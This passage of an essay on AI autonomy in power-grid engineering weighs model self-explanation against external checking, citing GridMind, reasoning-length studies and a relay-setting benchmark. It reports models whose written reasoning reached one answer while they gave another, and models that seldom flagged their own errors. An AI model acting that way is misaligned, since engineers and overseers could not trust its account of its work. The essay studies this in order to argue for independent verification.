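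Supporters of wider autonomy can reply that capable general models need less of a track record because they can explain, check and repair their work. A relay with the wrong reach will repeat the same error until an engineer changes the setting. In one GridMind example, pandapower reported that it had solved a case, and an automatic check rated the solution 7.2 out of 10. The agent noted that generators were producing 3,868 MW while customers were drawing 4,242 MW, suggested possible causes and recommended checking the data.

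The example supports the reply, though one line of ordinary code comparing supply with demand would have caught the same error. It also qualifies a claim by Kibaek Kim, who co-developed GridMind. Argonne National Laboratory quotes him as saying that all numerical results "are verified before they're shared with the user".

Extra reasoning can catch mistakes too. When Kelly and colleagues let Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer, its consistent accuracy rose from 55 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on questions about images. There is time for longer reasoning when planning tomorrow's outages, but not when clearing a fault.

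A model's explanations are weaker evidence than they appear. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 cases in which a model made an error while following a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the response reached the right result step by step but then gave a different final answer. Most of the 132 cases came from small models, but they show that sound written reasoning does not guarantee the right action. Models also did not reliably warn of their errors. When they gave wrong answers, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 per cent of cases, Google's in 14 and OpenAI's in 7.

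An outside check removes the need to trust the explanation. Trashchenkov's benchmark gives agents 41 kinds of power-engineering task, including choosing settings for distance relays. A program recomputes the physics and ignores the agent's written justification, because a well-argued relay setting can still be wrong. The best agents scored close to the maximum on these small, simplified problems. Trashchenkov also treated a task that every agent failed as a possible sign of a faulty task or checker, and this exposed a bug that earlier checks had missed.

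The reply is therefore most convincing for work that somebody can check before it takes effect, such as relay settings or control code with a machine-checked proof. Ordinary software can recompute a proposed setting, and an engineer can review it. The relay that uses the setting will still behave predictably after the general model that proposed it has been replaced.
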